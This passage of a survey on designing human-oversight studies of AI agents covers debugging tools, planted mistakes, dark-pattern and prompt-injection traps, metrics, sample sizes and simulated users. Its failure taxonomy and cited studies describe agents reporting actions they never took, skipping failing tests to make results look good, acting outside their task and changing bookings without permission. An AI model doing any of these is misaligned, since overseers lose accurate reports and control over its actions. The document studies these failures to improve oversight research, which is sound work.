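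Rewinding also has limits. For the browsing agent, AGDebugger saves the web address and the position on the page, but it cannot restore the website's own records. For example, if the agent has sent an email, rewinding to an earlier message will not unsend it.

Epperson and colleagues studied 14 people at Microsoft, all with experience of language models. Six looked for errors in two failed runs, which contained 71 and 90 messages. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about 10 of them reading before they tried an edit. The other eight received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer, but only two succeeded. This agent team consistently failed the tasks used in the study, so the result may exaggerate the difficulty. Still, these eight people knew what had gone wrong and could change any message, so they had much more information and control than most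 users of an agent.

Microsoft's *AGDebugger* (2025) is probably most useful to oversight researchers before a study begins. They could insert an error at a chosen message, see how it affects later steps, and then show the finished run to participants. AGDebugger has an MIT licence, but both developer tools depend on AutoGen, a framework that Microsoft has put into maintenance mode, with no new features planned.

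### Choosing between agents

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks people to compare agents instead of supervising one. A user chooses a Windows or Ubuntu computer in the cloud, sets up its files or websites and writes a task. Two anonymous agents attempt the task on identical machines. The user watches both recordings, votes for the better agent or a tie, and can mark whether each was correct and safe. The site reveals the agents' names only afterwards.

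The platform gathered 3,418 votes from 1,058 users, and Wang and colleagues kept 2,201 after filtering. Correct work was the strongest predictor of a vote, although users sometimes preferred an agent that failed but made sensible progress or tried to fix its mistakes. The votes are good evidence of what people like, but they don't test oversight well because voters cannot correct a plan or stop a bad action. A voter could also miss that an agent copied the wrong file and vote for it because the recording looked convincing.

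The agents could ask the user questions, and those that asked once or twice won more often than those that never asked or asked many times. The better agents may have been better at choosing when to ask, so making a weak agent ask two questions might not improve it. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the number of questions while keeping the model and task the same.

### The experiment around the agent

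A study also needs consent forms, random assignment and questionnaires, and some newer platforms are built around these. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) lets researchers describe a whole live experiment in one configuration file, including how to match participants, which AI agents join them and what workspace they share. Other teams can inspect and reuse the file, which makes it easier to repeat a study exactly. Researchers still have to supply the oversight mechanism.

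*From SERPs to Agents* (2026) presents UXLab, which has a dashboard for the same purpose. In an example study that took less than two hours to set up, participants felt less in control with an agent that planned several searches than with a system that searched once before answering. The two systems differed in their prompts as well as their degree of autonomy, so the cause of this result is unclear. UXLab's ratings also did not measure whether participants could stop a mistake, which is different from feeling in control.

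The table compares the main designs, with Magentic-UI included for reference.

| Platform | Type of task | Form of control | Can the person act at any time? | Logging | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Web, files and code | Plan review, approval prompts, takeover | Yes | Database of interactions, saved agent states | MIT |
| CowPilot | Websites in Chrome | Reject a step, pause, or act instead | Yes, but unopposed steps run within five seconds | Agent and human actions, interventions | None named; conflicting statements about the code |
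| Collaborative Gym | Travel plans, literature reviews, data analysis | Edit shared work, send messages | Yes | Actions and messages from both parties | MIT |
| ResearStudio | Research with search, files and code | Pause; edit the plan, files or code | Yes | Activity log, file changes, session history | Public code; confirm terms before reuse |
| AgentGUI | Long tasks with files and code | Send messages, edit the task, switch models, request an audit | Yes | Steps, timing, model use, copies of files | MIT |
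| AGDebugger | Finding faults in agent teams | Pause, step through, edit messages, rewind | Yes | Messages, saved states, branches | MIT |
| AutoGen Studio | Building and testing agent teams | Configure before a run, review afterwards | No pausing or rewinding in the 2024 design | Messages, costs, tool use | MIT |
| Computer Agent Arena | Users' own desktop tasks | Vote after the run | No, though agents can ask for help | Screens, actions, times, votes | Open-source licence promised but not named |

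## Setting up a test: the agent's mistakes and the measures of success

A study of oversight needs an agent that makes mistakes. If the agent does everything right, a careful supervisor gets the same result as one who approves everything without reading. Researchers can wait for a real agent to go wrong, replay a recorded run in which one did, write the mistakes into a script, or ask a colleague to play the agent.

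### Where the mistakes come from

With a live agent, a real model does the task while the participant supervises, as in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The agent makes real mistakes and reacts when someone corrects it. However, one participant might see three mistakes and the next none, and a vendor could update the model during the study. A live agent with a working payment card can also do damage, so researchers need to give it fake accounts or copies of websites.

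A recording of a real run shows every participant the same mistakes at the same moments, without any risk of a real purchase, but it can't respond to what participants do.

In a scripted study, researchers decide the agent's actions in advance. Yan's participants all supervised the same 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach). A script is easy to repeat, but how believable its mistakes are depends on the researcher's skill.

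Researchers can also script only the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent whose first attempt at some tasks contained a planted defect. Participants could then run the code, edit it or question the agent. Some defects made the code fail the automatic checks participants had to run, while others did not, so the team could see whether people looked for defects even when the checks passed.

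In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher plays the agent. The researcher can make a chosen mistake and still respond to almost any request, but has to treat every participant alike, which is hard over many sessions.

| Source of mistakes | Realism | Repeatability | Risk of real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live agent | High | Low | Highest, unless the accounts and sites are fake |
| Recorded run | Real mistakes, but no real interaction | High | None during the session |
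| Scripted agent | Depends on the script | High | Very low in a simulation |
| Person playing the agent | Planned mistakes, flexible responses | Moderate | Low on a mock website |

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study at Apple, used the Wizard-of-Oz method with 20 people from a large technology company. Participants typed requests into a chat window and watched the browser over a video call, while a researcher in another room controlled the mouse. Each person did six tasks on a holiday-rental or shopping site. In one task the agent got stuck in a loop looking for an unavailable option. In another it chose the wrong option and carried on as normal. Two more tasks involved a purchase and contact with another person.

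Many participants pressed the interrupt button when they saw the agent make a mistake or get stuck in a loop, and often wanted to then give it a new instruction. They wanted the agent to ask before irreversible steps but not before routine ones. Some pointed out that an interrupt button is little use to someone who has looked away.

The study is a good source of ideas about what people want from an agent but weak evidence of how well they supervise one. Cheng and colleagues encouraged participants to think aloud, which probably kept their attention on the screen. The team analysed what participants said but did not report how many mistakes participants missed.

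### Traps on the page

Researchers can also plant the cause of a mistake in a website. One option is a prompt injection, an attack such as text in a page that tells the agent to send the user's details to a stranger. Another is a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they did not intend, such as a ticked box that adds insurance to an order. A supervisor can in principle see the ticked box, but may have no way of seeing an instruction hidden in the page's code. If the supervisor couldn't see the instruction, a failure to stop the agent reveals more about the interface than about the supervisor.

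Traps on invented websites are easy to control but may look artificial. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a browser extension to insert dark patterns into live websites. Each of its 313 tasks, spread across 55 sites, leads the user past a trap. Most of the 29 people who tried the tasks did not notice that the researchers had added anything. Both people and agents avoided each of three kinds of trap less than half the time: options selected in advance, tricky wording and hidden information. People and agents worked separately, though, so the study does not show how well a person supervises an agent on these sites.

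A trap also needs a control, because an agent might fail a task that was too hard even without the trap. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), leading agents completed more than 99% of the tasks once the researchers removed the dark patterns, so the traps caused the failures. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) uses pairs of tasks that differ only in one chart, which is clean in one version and misleading in the other. Oversight researchers could borrow this method. If half the participants supervise an agent on the clean page, the researchers also learn how often people stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

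### Twenty-two people and sixteen dark patterns

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested supervision directly. They built 16 websites in the style of well-known shopping, social media and video services. Each had one dark pattern and one ordinary task, such as buying a product or posting a comment.

The team first ran six agents through the sites without supervision. Some agents noticed a trap but did nothing about it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3, for example, noted that a consent box was already ticked and left it ticked. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding eleven of the traps by itself and pausing to ask the user about the other five. Tang and colleagues chose it for the study with people so that participants would not just be correcting an obviously weak agent.

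In a Zoom session of about an hour, each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator. Tang and colleagues varied the order of the tasks and conditions, and did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns. In the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording of Operator's browser beside a written account of its plan. They could pause the video at any time. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement.

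The table shows how often people avoided each trap. It leaves out four traps that everyone avoided in both conditions: added steps, too many choices, false urgency and shaming.

| Dark pattern | Person alone | Person supervising | Operator by itself, earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% | Paused to ask |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% | Paused to ask |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% | Paused to ask |
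| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Paused to ask |
| Relevant information disguised as unimportant | 20.0% | 33.3% | Paused to ask |
| Bait and switch | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided |
| Details held back until late in the task | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Layout that favours one option | 90.9% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Emotional manipulation | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Nagging | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided |
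| Claims of scarcity or popularity | 90.9% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Misleading signs of what others chose | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided |

Tang and colleagues' figures show an improvement with supervision in ten of the 16 tasks, no change in four and a decline in two, although they write that supervision helped in 14. A simple average of the 16 rates rises from 72% to about 85%. Each rate is based on only about eleven people, so the decline for registration could be due to one or two of them.

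It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the supervisors. Operator avoided eleven of the traps without help, so supervisors had little to add on those. The five traps where it paused to ask are a better test of the supervisors, assuming it behaved the same way in the recordings. On those five, average avoidance rose from 33% for people alone to 54% for supervisors, who still fell for nearly half of the traps.

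Participants could also succeed without recognising a trap. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Someone who stopped every task at the first opportunity would have scored very well without buying anything.

Supervision also seemed to narrow people's attention. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Some looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed the manipulation around the others. Eight described switching back and forth between the plan and the browser, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

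The study is useful evidence about whether people notice an agent's mistakes and object, but because the runs were recordings, it can't measure takeover or show whether a correction would have worked. Participants could not untick a box, ask Operator why it had picked a product, or give it a new instruction and watch the result. They could pause the video, whereas a live agent might finish a click before anyone reacts. The purchases were also fictional, so a participant who skipped a task lost nothing, while a real shopper would still need the product.

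### Do planted mistakes resemble real ones?

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, provide a way to check. They collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. They sorted the 6,623 failures in those posts into 23 categories and seven groups.

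| Group of failures | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time or resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Departure from instructions or plans | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports an action it never took |
| Wrong limits on its own authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a drastic step without asking |
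| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | The agent flatters the user or sounds too certain |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The agent skips a failing test to make the results look good |

Some planted mistakes match these reports well. The loop in the Apple study belongs to the largest group, and the wrong option is an ignored instruction. Yan's overreach resembles the 7.5% of reports in which an agent acted outside its task. Dark patterns match less well, because none of the 23 categories is about a website misleading an agent. That doesn't prove such cases are rare, since a user who discovers an unwanted subscription may blame the agent without ever learning about the ticked box.

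False reports deserve more attention from researchers. In 10.3% of the failures, an agent claimed to have done something it had not. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but had reported changing it. A researcher could easily plant the same mistake and count how many people open the files to check.

The percentages show what people post about, which may differ from what usually happens to them. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between a failure's rank on Reddit and how many people had experienced it. For example, excessive flattery or apology accounted for 1.3% of the reports, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had seen it. The largest communities were mainly about coding, and the team excluded failures caused by lack of ability, such as being unable to solve a programming problem. The taxonomy is therefore a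 good list of mistakes to consider, but researchers shouldn't use its percentages to decide how often each one should appear in a test.

People in the survey also expected more severe failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 across the categories. They were judging written scenarios, so this does not measure how well people detect failures. Still, a study that plants only obvious mistakes could overestimate how well supervision works in the most serious cases.

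### What to measure

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that checking for an approval button is not enough, and that researchers should measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery. For a study of an agent that takes actions, the main measures are:

- **Harmful actions that arise:** how many the agent attempts before anyone steps in.
- **Share stopped:** the proportion of those actions that the person or the software blocks in time.
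- **Legitimate actions refused:** the proportion of necessary, authorised actions that the person or the software blocks by mistake.
- **Time spent:** all the time the person gives to supervision, including any setup. Yan, for instance, included the time that participants spent writing rules.
- **Workload:** how demanding the job feels. Dissanayake and colleagues used NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about demands such as mental effort and frustration.
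- **Confidence:** how sure people are that the result is right, which researchers can compare with whether it is.

Researchers should report both the share of harmful actions that people stopped and the legitimate actions they refused, because a person who refuses everything prevents all the harm but gets no work done. Yan reported both for this reason. Tang and colleagues did not report how often people ended a task that was going well, so it is hard to tell how much of the avoided harm was due to good judgment.

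Participants' confidence is a poor substitute for the other measures. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence ratings alone would not have revealed most of these failures.

Totals also don't show the order of events. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) proposes logging a "delegation trace" for each task. The trace would cover how much work the user hands over, what they then check or change, and whether they notice a problem and take back control. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a whole trip, checks only the hotel, and spots a wrong flight date on the payment page. A log that recorded only "approved" or "refused" would omit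 most of this. The proposal also covers circumstances such as time pressure, the stakes and how capable the user believes the agent to be. Chiatti and colleagues have not yet built or tested it.

Mittal and colleagues use the same term for records that pair what users expected with what the agent did, which agent companies could share with researchers. The records would need privacy protections, but they could help researchers plant more realistic mistakes.

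Even with a detailed log, a researcher who treats clicks and keystrokes as signs of good supervision could easily rate the less effective supervisors higher. In the coding study, people who fixed a silent defect spent about 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who fixed it may have been reading or thinking during that time.

### Equal harm, different failures

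If each task has at most one problem, researchers can work out the overall rate of harm like this:

**harm = P(problem arises) × P(not stopped | it arises)**

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The invented numbers below show how two designs can produce the same amount of harm in different ways.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Problems that arise | 40 | 20 |
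| Problems that users stop | 30 | 10 |
| Problems that get through | 10 | 10 |
| Harm | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 |

In design A, the agent often goes wrong, but users catch most of its mistakes. Design B has fewer problems, perhaps because users review the plan, but its users miss half of those that remain. The developers of A should try to prevent more problems, while the developers of B should make problems easier to see. Design A also depends more on its users, since 40 problems would get through if they all stopped paying attention, compared with 20 in B.

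A's users stopped 75% of the problems and B's users stopped only 50%, but A's users are not necessarily better supervisors, because the two groups may have faced different problems. Suppose that without plan review, 40 problems arise, of which 20 are obvious and 20 are subtle. Users stop 18 of the obvious ones and 8 of the subtle ones, or 65% overall, and 14 get through. If plan review prevents all 20 obvious problems and users still stop 8 of the 20 subtle ones, the share stopped falls to 40%, even though users are just as good at spotting subtle problems as before and only 12 problems get through.

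Yan's study has this difficulty. Participants who wrote their own rules saw a prompt for an overreach action only if their rule told the agent to ask, while the other groups saw one for every such action. Comparing approval rates between the groups therefore means comparing different mixtures of people and actions. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the design determines which problems reach the user.

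To find out which design is safer, researchers should compare the harm across all tasks, including those in which no problem arose. To test whether a screen helps people notice a problem, they can plant the same problem at the same point for everyone. This makes the test of noticing fair, but it doesn't measure how well a design prevents problems.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose that people stop 50% of planted mistakes with an existing prompt, and researchers hope that a new prompt will raise this to 70%. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real. They also accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations needed in each group:

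**n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.6 is the average of the two rates. The top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so each group needs about 93 observations. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, would take nearly 390 per group. The dark-patterns study had about eleven people in each condition for each trap, so it could reliably detect only very large differences for any one trap.

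Researchers can save money by asking each person to make several decisions, but these are not independent. Someone who reads one prompt carefully will probably read the next one carefully too. The intraclass correlation, written as ρ, measures how similar one person's decisions are, usually from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical decisions. If each person makes m decisions, researchers have to multiply the required number of decisions by:

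**1 + (m − 1)ρ**

With eight decisions per person and a ρ of 0.2, this comes to 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. Each group now needs about 223 decisions, which means 28 people instead of the 12 a simple count would suggest. If 20 people make eight decisions each, their 160 decisions are equivalent to only about 67 independent ones.

Real answers from one person can be much more similar than that. Chiatti and colleagues asked 56 people, seven times each, whether they would reject an AI's help with a similar future task, use it but check the result, or hand the task over completely. The differences between people in their statistical model imply a ρ of roughly 0.85. By the same formula, the 392 answers are worth about 64 independent ones, only slightly more than the 56 participants. This ρ is only a rough guide to how similar one person's decisions about approval prompts would be, because it describes an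 underlying scale in the model and is based on what people said they would do.

The formula applies when different people try each design. If everyone tries both, researchers can compare each person with themselves, which removes much of the effect of differences between people and often reduces the number of participants needed. But practice with one design may change how people use the other.

Adding more people does not make up for having too few tasks. In the coding study, the share of participants who fixed the silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A study of a thousand people with a single planted mistake could give a very precise result for that mistake and still be a poor predictor of how people would handle a different one.

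## Replacing the person with a simulated user

A study with hundreds of participants is slow and expensive, and researchers may have to repeat it when the agent changes. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes a choice between human studies that do not scale and benchmarks that leave the human out. Many researchers avoid this choice by using a simulated user, a language model that plays the human in a test.

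Shao and colleagues collected 150 sessions with real people on Collaborative Gym and ran nearly 2,500 with a simulated user. Few volunteers would complete 312 tasks even once, but with the simulated user the researchers could run the same 312 tasks on all eight combinations of two collaborative agent designs and four language models.

### How a simulated user works

Researchers usually give the simulated user information that the agent lacks, so that the agent has a reason to consult it. In Collaborative Gym's travel task, the simulated user knows the budget and any special requests about accommodation, while the agent sees only the opening request. Researchers also write a prompt to set the simulated user's behaviour. For Magentic-UI, Mozannar and colleagues prompted the simulated user to guide the agent without giving away the answer.

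The test also needs rules for when the simulated user may speak. In Magentic-UI, the simulated user could comment on the plan, reply when the agent asked for help, and supply a final answer if the agent had none, but it could not interrupt. In Collaborative Gym, the simulated user receives a notification when the shared work changes, then chooses to answer a question, give feedback, edit the work, do nothing or finish the task. It can therefore correct an agent that has not asked for help.

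*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns these rules into settings, with five levels of human authority that range from an agent working alone to a person leading the work. In one task, a customer wanted the cheapest flights on the following day. The agent working alone kept the customer's business-class cabin and changed the booking without permission. As an equal partner, it asked about the cabin, got approval and booked economy. When the simulated human led, the result was also correct but took 50% more turns. Across the benchmark, equal partnership led to success on up to 65.4% of the tasks that agents had failed alone. Giving the human more authority than that sometimes made the results worse.

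### Magentic-UI's test on GAIA

Mozannar and colleagues used 162 questions from GAIA, with GPT-4o running the agents throughout. They tried two simulated users, neither of which could browse or run code. One was o4-mini, which is stronger than GPT-4o on many tasks. The other was GPT-4o with side information, including a human-written plan for solving each question.

| | Agent alone | Stronger model as user | User with side information |
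|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30.3% | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Gain in percentage points | – | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Relative gain | – | 41% | 71% |
| Tasks in which the agent asked for help | – | 4.3% | 10% |
| Average requests in those tasks | – | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The 71% is a relative gain, because 21.6 is 71% of 30.3. In absolute terms, the agent and its best-informed user got about 35 more of the 162 questions right, but still got nearly half of the 162 wrong.

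It is hard to say how much of this gain came from oversight, because the human-written plans often contained the answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned the prompt to prevent leaks, but the simulated user still revealed the answer in about 8 tasks, or 6% of those in which the agent gave the final answer itself. In about 29 other tasks, or 18% of the total, the simulated user supplied the final answer. The two groups total about 37 tasks, slightly more than the whole gain. Some of the supplied answers were probably wrong, and the agent might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, so these tasks likely account for only part of the gain. Even so, the result doesn't show that guidance alone would have helped much.

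The stronger model had no such plans, which makes its result easier to interpret. The agent asked it for help in only about 7 tasks but got about 20 more right, so most of the gain must have come from comments on the plan or from final answers. A second attempt by a better model might have produced the same gain without supervision. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make charts, similarly found that agents' scores depended mainly on the capability of the simulated user's model.

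Researchers could separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of oversight by adding a third condition in which the agent receives the side information directly. If the agent scored 51.9% alone in that condition, the conversation with the user would have added nothing.

Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time. But few real users have a written solution in front of them, so the figures could be too high. The test also provides little evidence about preventing harm, since GAIA scores only whether the final answer is right.

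### Collaborative Gym with simulated and real users

Shao and colleagues ran the same kind of agent, again on GPT-4o, with a simulated user and with 99 real people. The people completed 50 sessions on each of three tasks. A task counted as delivered if the shared document contained anything at the end. The simulated sessions were limited to 30 steps.

| | Travel plans | Literature reviews | Data analysis |
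|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated condition** | | | |
| Delivered, agent alone | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| Delivered, with simulated user | 74% | 97% | 89% |
| Quality, agent alone | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Quality, with simulated user | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| **Real condition** | | | |
| Delivered, with real user | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality, as rated by users | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Users who preferred the joint result to the agent's own | 86% | 66% | 74% |

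The quality scores all run from 0 to 1, but automatic graders produced the simulated ones and participants produced the real ones, so the two sets are not comparable.

In both conditions, finished work was better when the agent had a partner. However, the quality scores leave out undelivered work, which makes the simulated result look stronger than it is. If undelivered tasks count as zero, the agent with a simulated user scores 0.49 on travel plans, against 0.52 for the agent alone. It also scores slightly lower on data analysis, and higher only on literature reviews. The real users' preferences are better evidence for collaboration, although people may favour a result they helped to make.

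The delivery problem did not carry over to sessions with real participants. Shao and colleagues explain that these participants actively made sure the work got finished, whereas simulated sessions often failed because the agent ignored messages or repeated itself.

The kinds of failure were more alike in the real and simulated sessions. Shao and colleagues examined 150 sessions from each condition and found communication failures, such as not reporting progress, in 65% of real sessions and 80% of simulated ones. Failures of situational awareness, such as asking again about something the user had already answered, appeared in 40% and 47%, respectively. Across 26 types of failure, the rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.80. A developer could therefore have learned from the simulation alone that communication needed the most work. Agents misunderstood the limits of their tools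 less often in the simulation, in 13% of sessions compared with 28% of real ones. This may be because the real sessions used live search services and the simulated ones used fixed databases.

Shao and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of sessions and say which had a simulated user. When the judges made a choice, they were right 56.9% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. Yet the results from sessions with the simulated user were misleading about how often work would get finished.

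### Comparisons with real people

In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* still described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Several larger comparisons have appeared since.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from customers of a shop or airline. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and quietly work around the agent's mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of people's messages. 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

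Because of this uniformity, running one simulated user many times is a poor substitute for testing with many different people.

Testing with a simulated user can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria act as the user in 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. With American users, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39% of the time on tasks where its success rate in simulation was 60%. Part of the first gap may be chance, because the researchers chose those tasks for having failed every time, and a sixth simulated run might have succeeded.

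Simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 20 percentage points between simulated and real success rates, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

For oversight, the causes of failure may matter more than the number of failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62% of the failures with real people to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. A developer relying on the simulation might keep improving the agent when people need clearer instructions or a better interface.

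A better model or prompt does not reliably fix these problems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that more capable models were not consistently more faithful. When they rewrote one simulated user's prompt to correct the differences they had found, some behaviours became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Researchers have also trained models specifically to act like users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants performed substantially worse in one such effort, and interprets this as exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulated users had hidden. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also saw lower success with four specialised user models, but attributed it to those models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions. A lower score alone therefore does not show that a simulated user is more realistic.

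Most of this evidence concerns customers, who want something from an agent but don't supervise its actions, so the results may differ for people who review plans or approve clicks. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), a study of assistants for a simulated cooking task, the simulated users behaved mostly like the 45 human participants but spoke to the assistant much more often. If simulated supervisors also speak more often than people do, they could make an agent that needs frequent correction look safer than it would be with human supervisors.

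### What the simulation leaves out

A simulated user normally reads every message in full, no matter how many came before. It has no other work to do and is always available. Unless researchers build in fatigue and distraction, the test cannot measure their effects.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models fatigue with a simple formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

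**reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is how many the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, but the catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th and is 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the system sent only the riskiest 64% of actions.

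Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed curve and is not a finding about people. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. To make the model realistic, researchers would have to fit the curve to data from real reviewers. They could look for people spending less time on each review but approving just as often, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests is a sign of fading attention.

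Misplaced trust is harder to simulate. In Mozannar and colleagues' study of twelve real users, one noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and accepted that as good enough. A simulated user instructed to check the work might reject both results, while a very agreeable one might accept almost anything.

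Researchers may not notice when a simulated user is too lenient. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built ten faults into simulated users, including an instruction to approve broken work. Three existing sets of quality checks each detected only five or six, and their combined scores were higher for the users that approved broken work. The team's own checks detected all ten, but its measures of group behaviour could not identify a group in which half the sessions had the approval fault.

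People also change their goals during a task. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, ten of the twelve participants altered the plan while the agent was working, with varying success. A simulated user with a fixed set of hidden facts has nothing to prompt such a change, so researchers have to script it, for instance by having the user lower the budget after the agent has chosen a hotel.

### Screening designs before a human trial

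Simulated users are still useful for finding faults that don't depend on human attention. A few hundred runs could reveal that an agent ignores corrections or that an approval prompt never appears. They could also help tune when an agent asks for help, and Mozannar and colleagues suggest using their simulated test to choose how to word the description that controls this in Magentic-UI. Simulated runs are much less suitable for testing whether people will notice a warning, because a model reading text does not scan a screen as a person does.

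Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Researchers should report whether the agents rank the same in both. Agreement between several different simulated users is somewhat reassuring, but it can't replace testing with people.

Researchers can also test a simulated user against recorded sessions before using it in a study. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from real coding sessions and checks whether they repeat what the original person did. It also checks whether the simulated user stops objecting when the agent avoids the action that the person had objected to. An oversight study could use the same method to catch a simulated supervisor that complains regardless of what the agent does.

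Screening can also reject a good design. If Shao and colleagues had kept only the agents that delivered the most work in simulation, they would have dropped the collaborative travel planner, whose results 86% of real users preferred. A team with twelve designs could test the best three from the simulation with real users, along with one or two that did badly, to check whether those do better with people.

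## Testing approval prompts and permission rules

An agent that asks for approval before every action gives its user many chances to catch a mistake, but frequent prompts can also lead the user to stop reading them. Researchers have tried having agents ask at better moments, letting users set rules in advance, and changing what the prompts show.

### When to ask

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) begins with observations of eight people using three existing agents. Most participants handled errors by looking at the final result (confirm), going back through the steps to find the first wrong one (diagnose), telling the agent how to fix it (correct), and waiting while it repeated everything from there (redo). Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step would have removed much of the benefit of using an agent.

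The team turned this pattern into a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

**T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D × (m − i) + F + R × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]**

C is the time to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, F the time to explain the fix, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step. V(j) is the lowest expected time from step j to the end, and is zero once the user has confirmed the last step. The sum covers each step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could occur. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance of no error is p^(j − i), and the chance that the first error comes at step m is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). The formula leaves out the agent's first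 run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.

Zhou and colleagues simulated image editing with timings of 10 seconds to confirm a result, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. With these timings, if an agent makes an error at step 2 of an eight-step task, a user who checks only at the end spends 96 seconds: 10 discovering the problem, 6 inspecting two steps, 70 waiting for the agent to redo seven steps and 10 confirming the new result. An extra check after step 4 reduces the total to 66 seconds because the agent has to redo only three steps. If the agent makes no errors, the extra check wastes 10 seconds.

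The table applies the formula to all possible errors, with fixed checkpoints. It leaves out the time to explain fixes, which is the same on average for every schedule.

| When the user checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 68 seconds |
| After steps 4 and 8 | 57 seconds |
| After every second step | 66 seconds |
| After every step | 100 seconds |

The best schedule depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a 16-step simulation, the model's schedule had a check after nearly every step when reliability was 70% or lower, but only one, at the end, when reliability was 99%.

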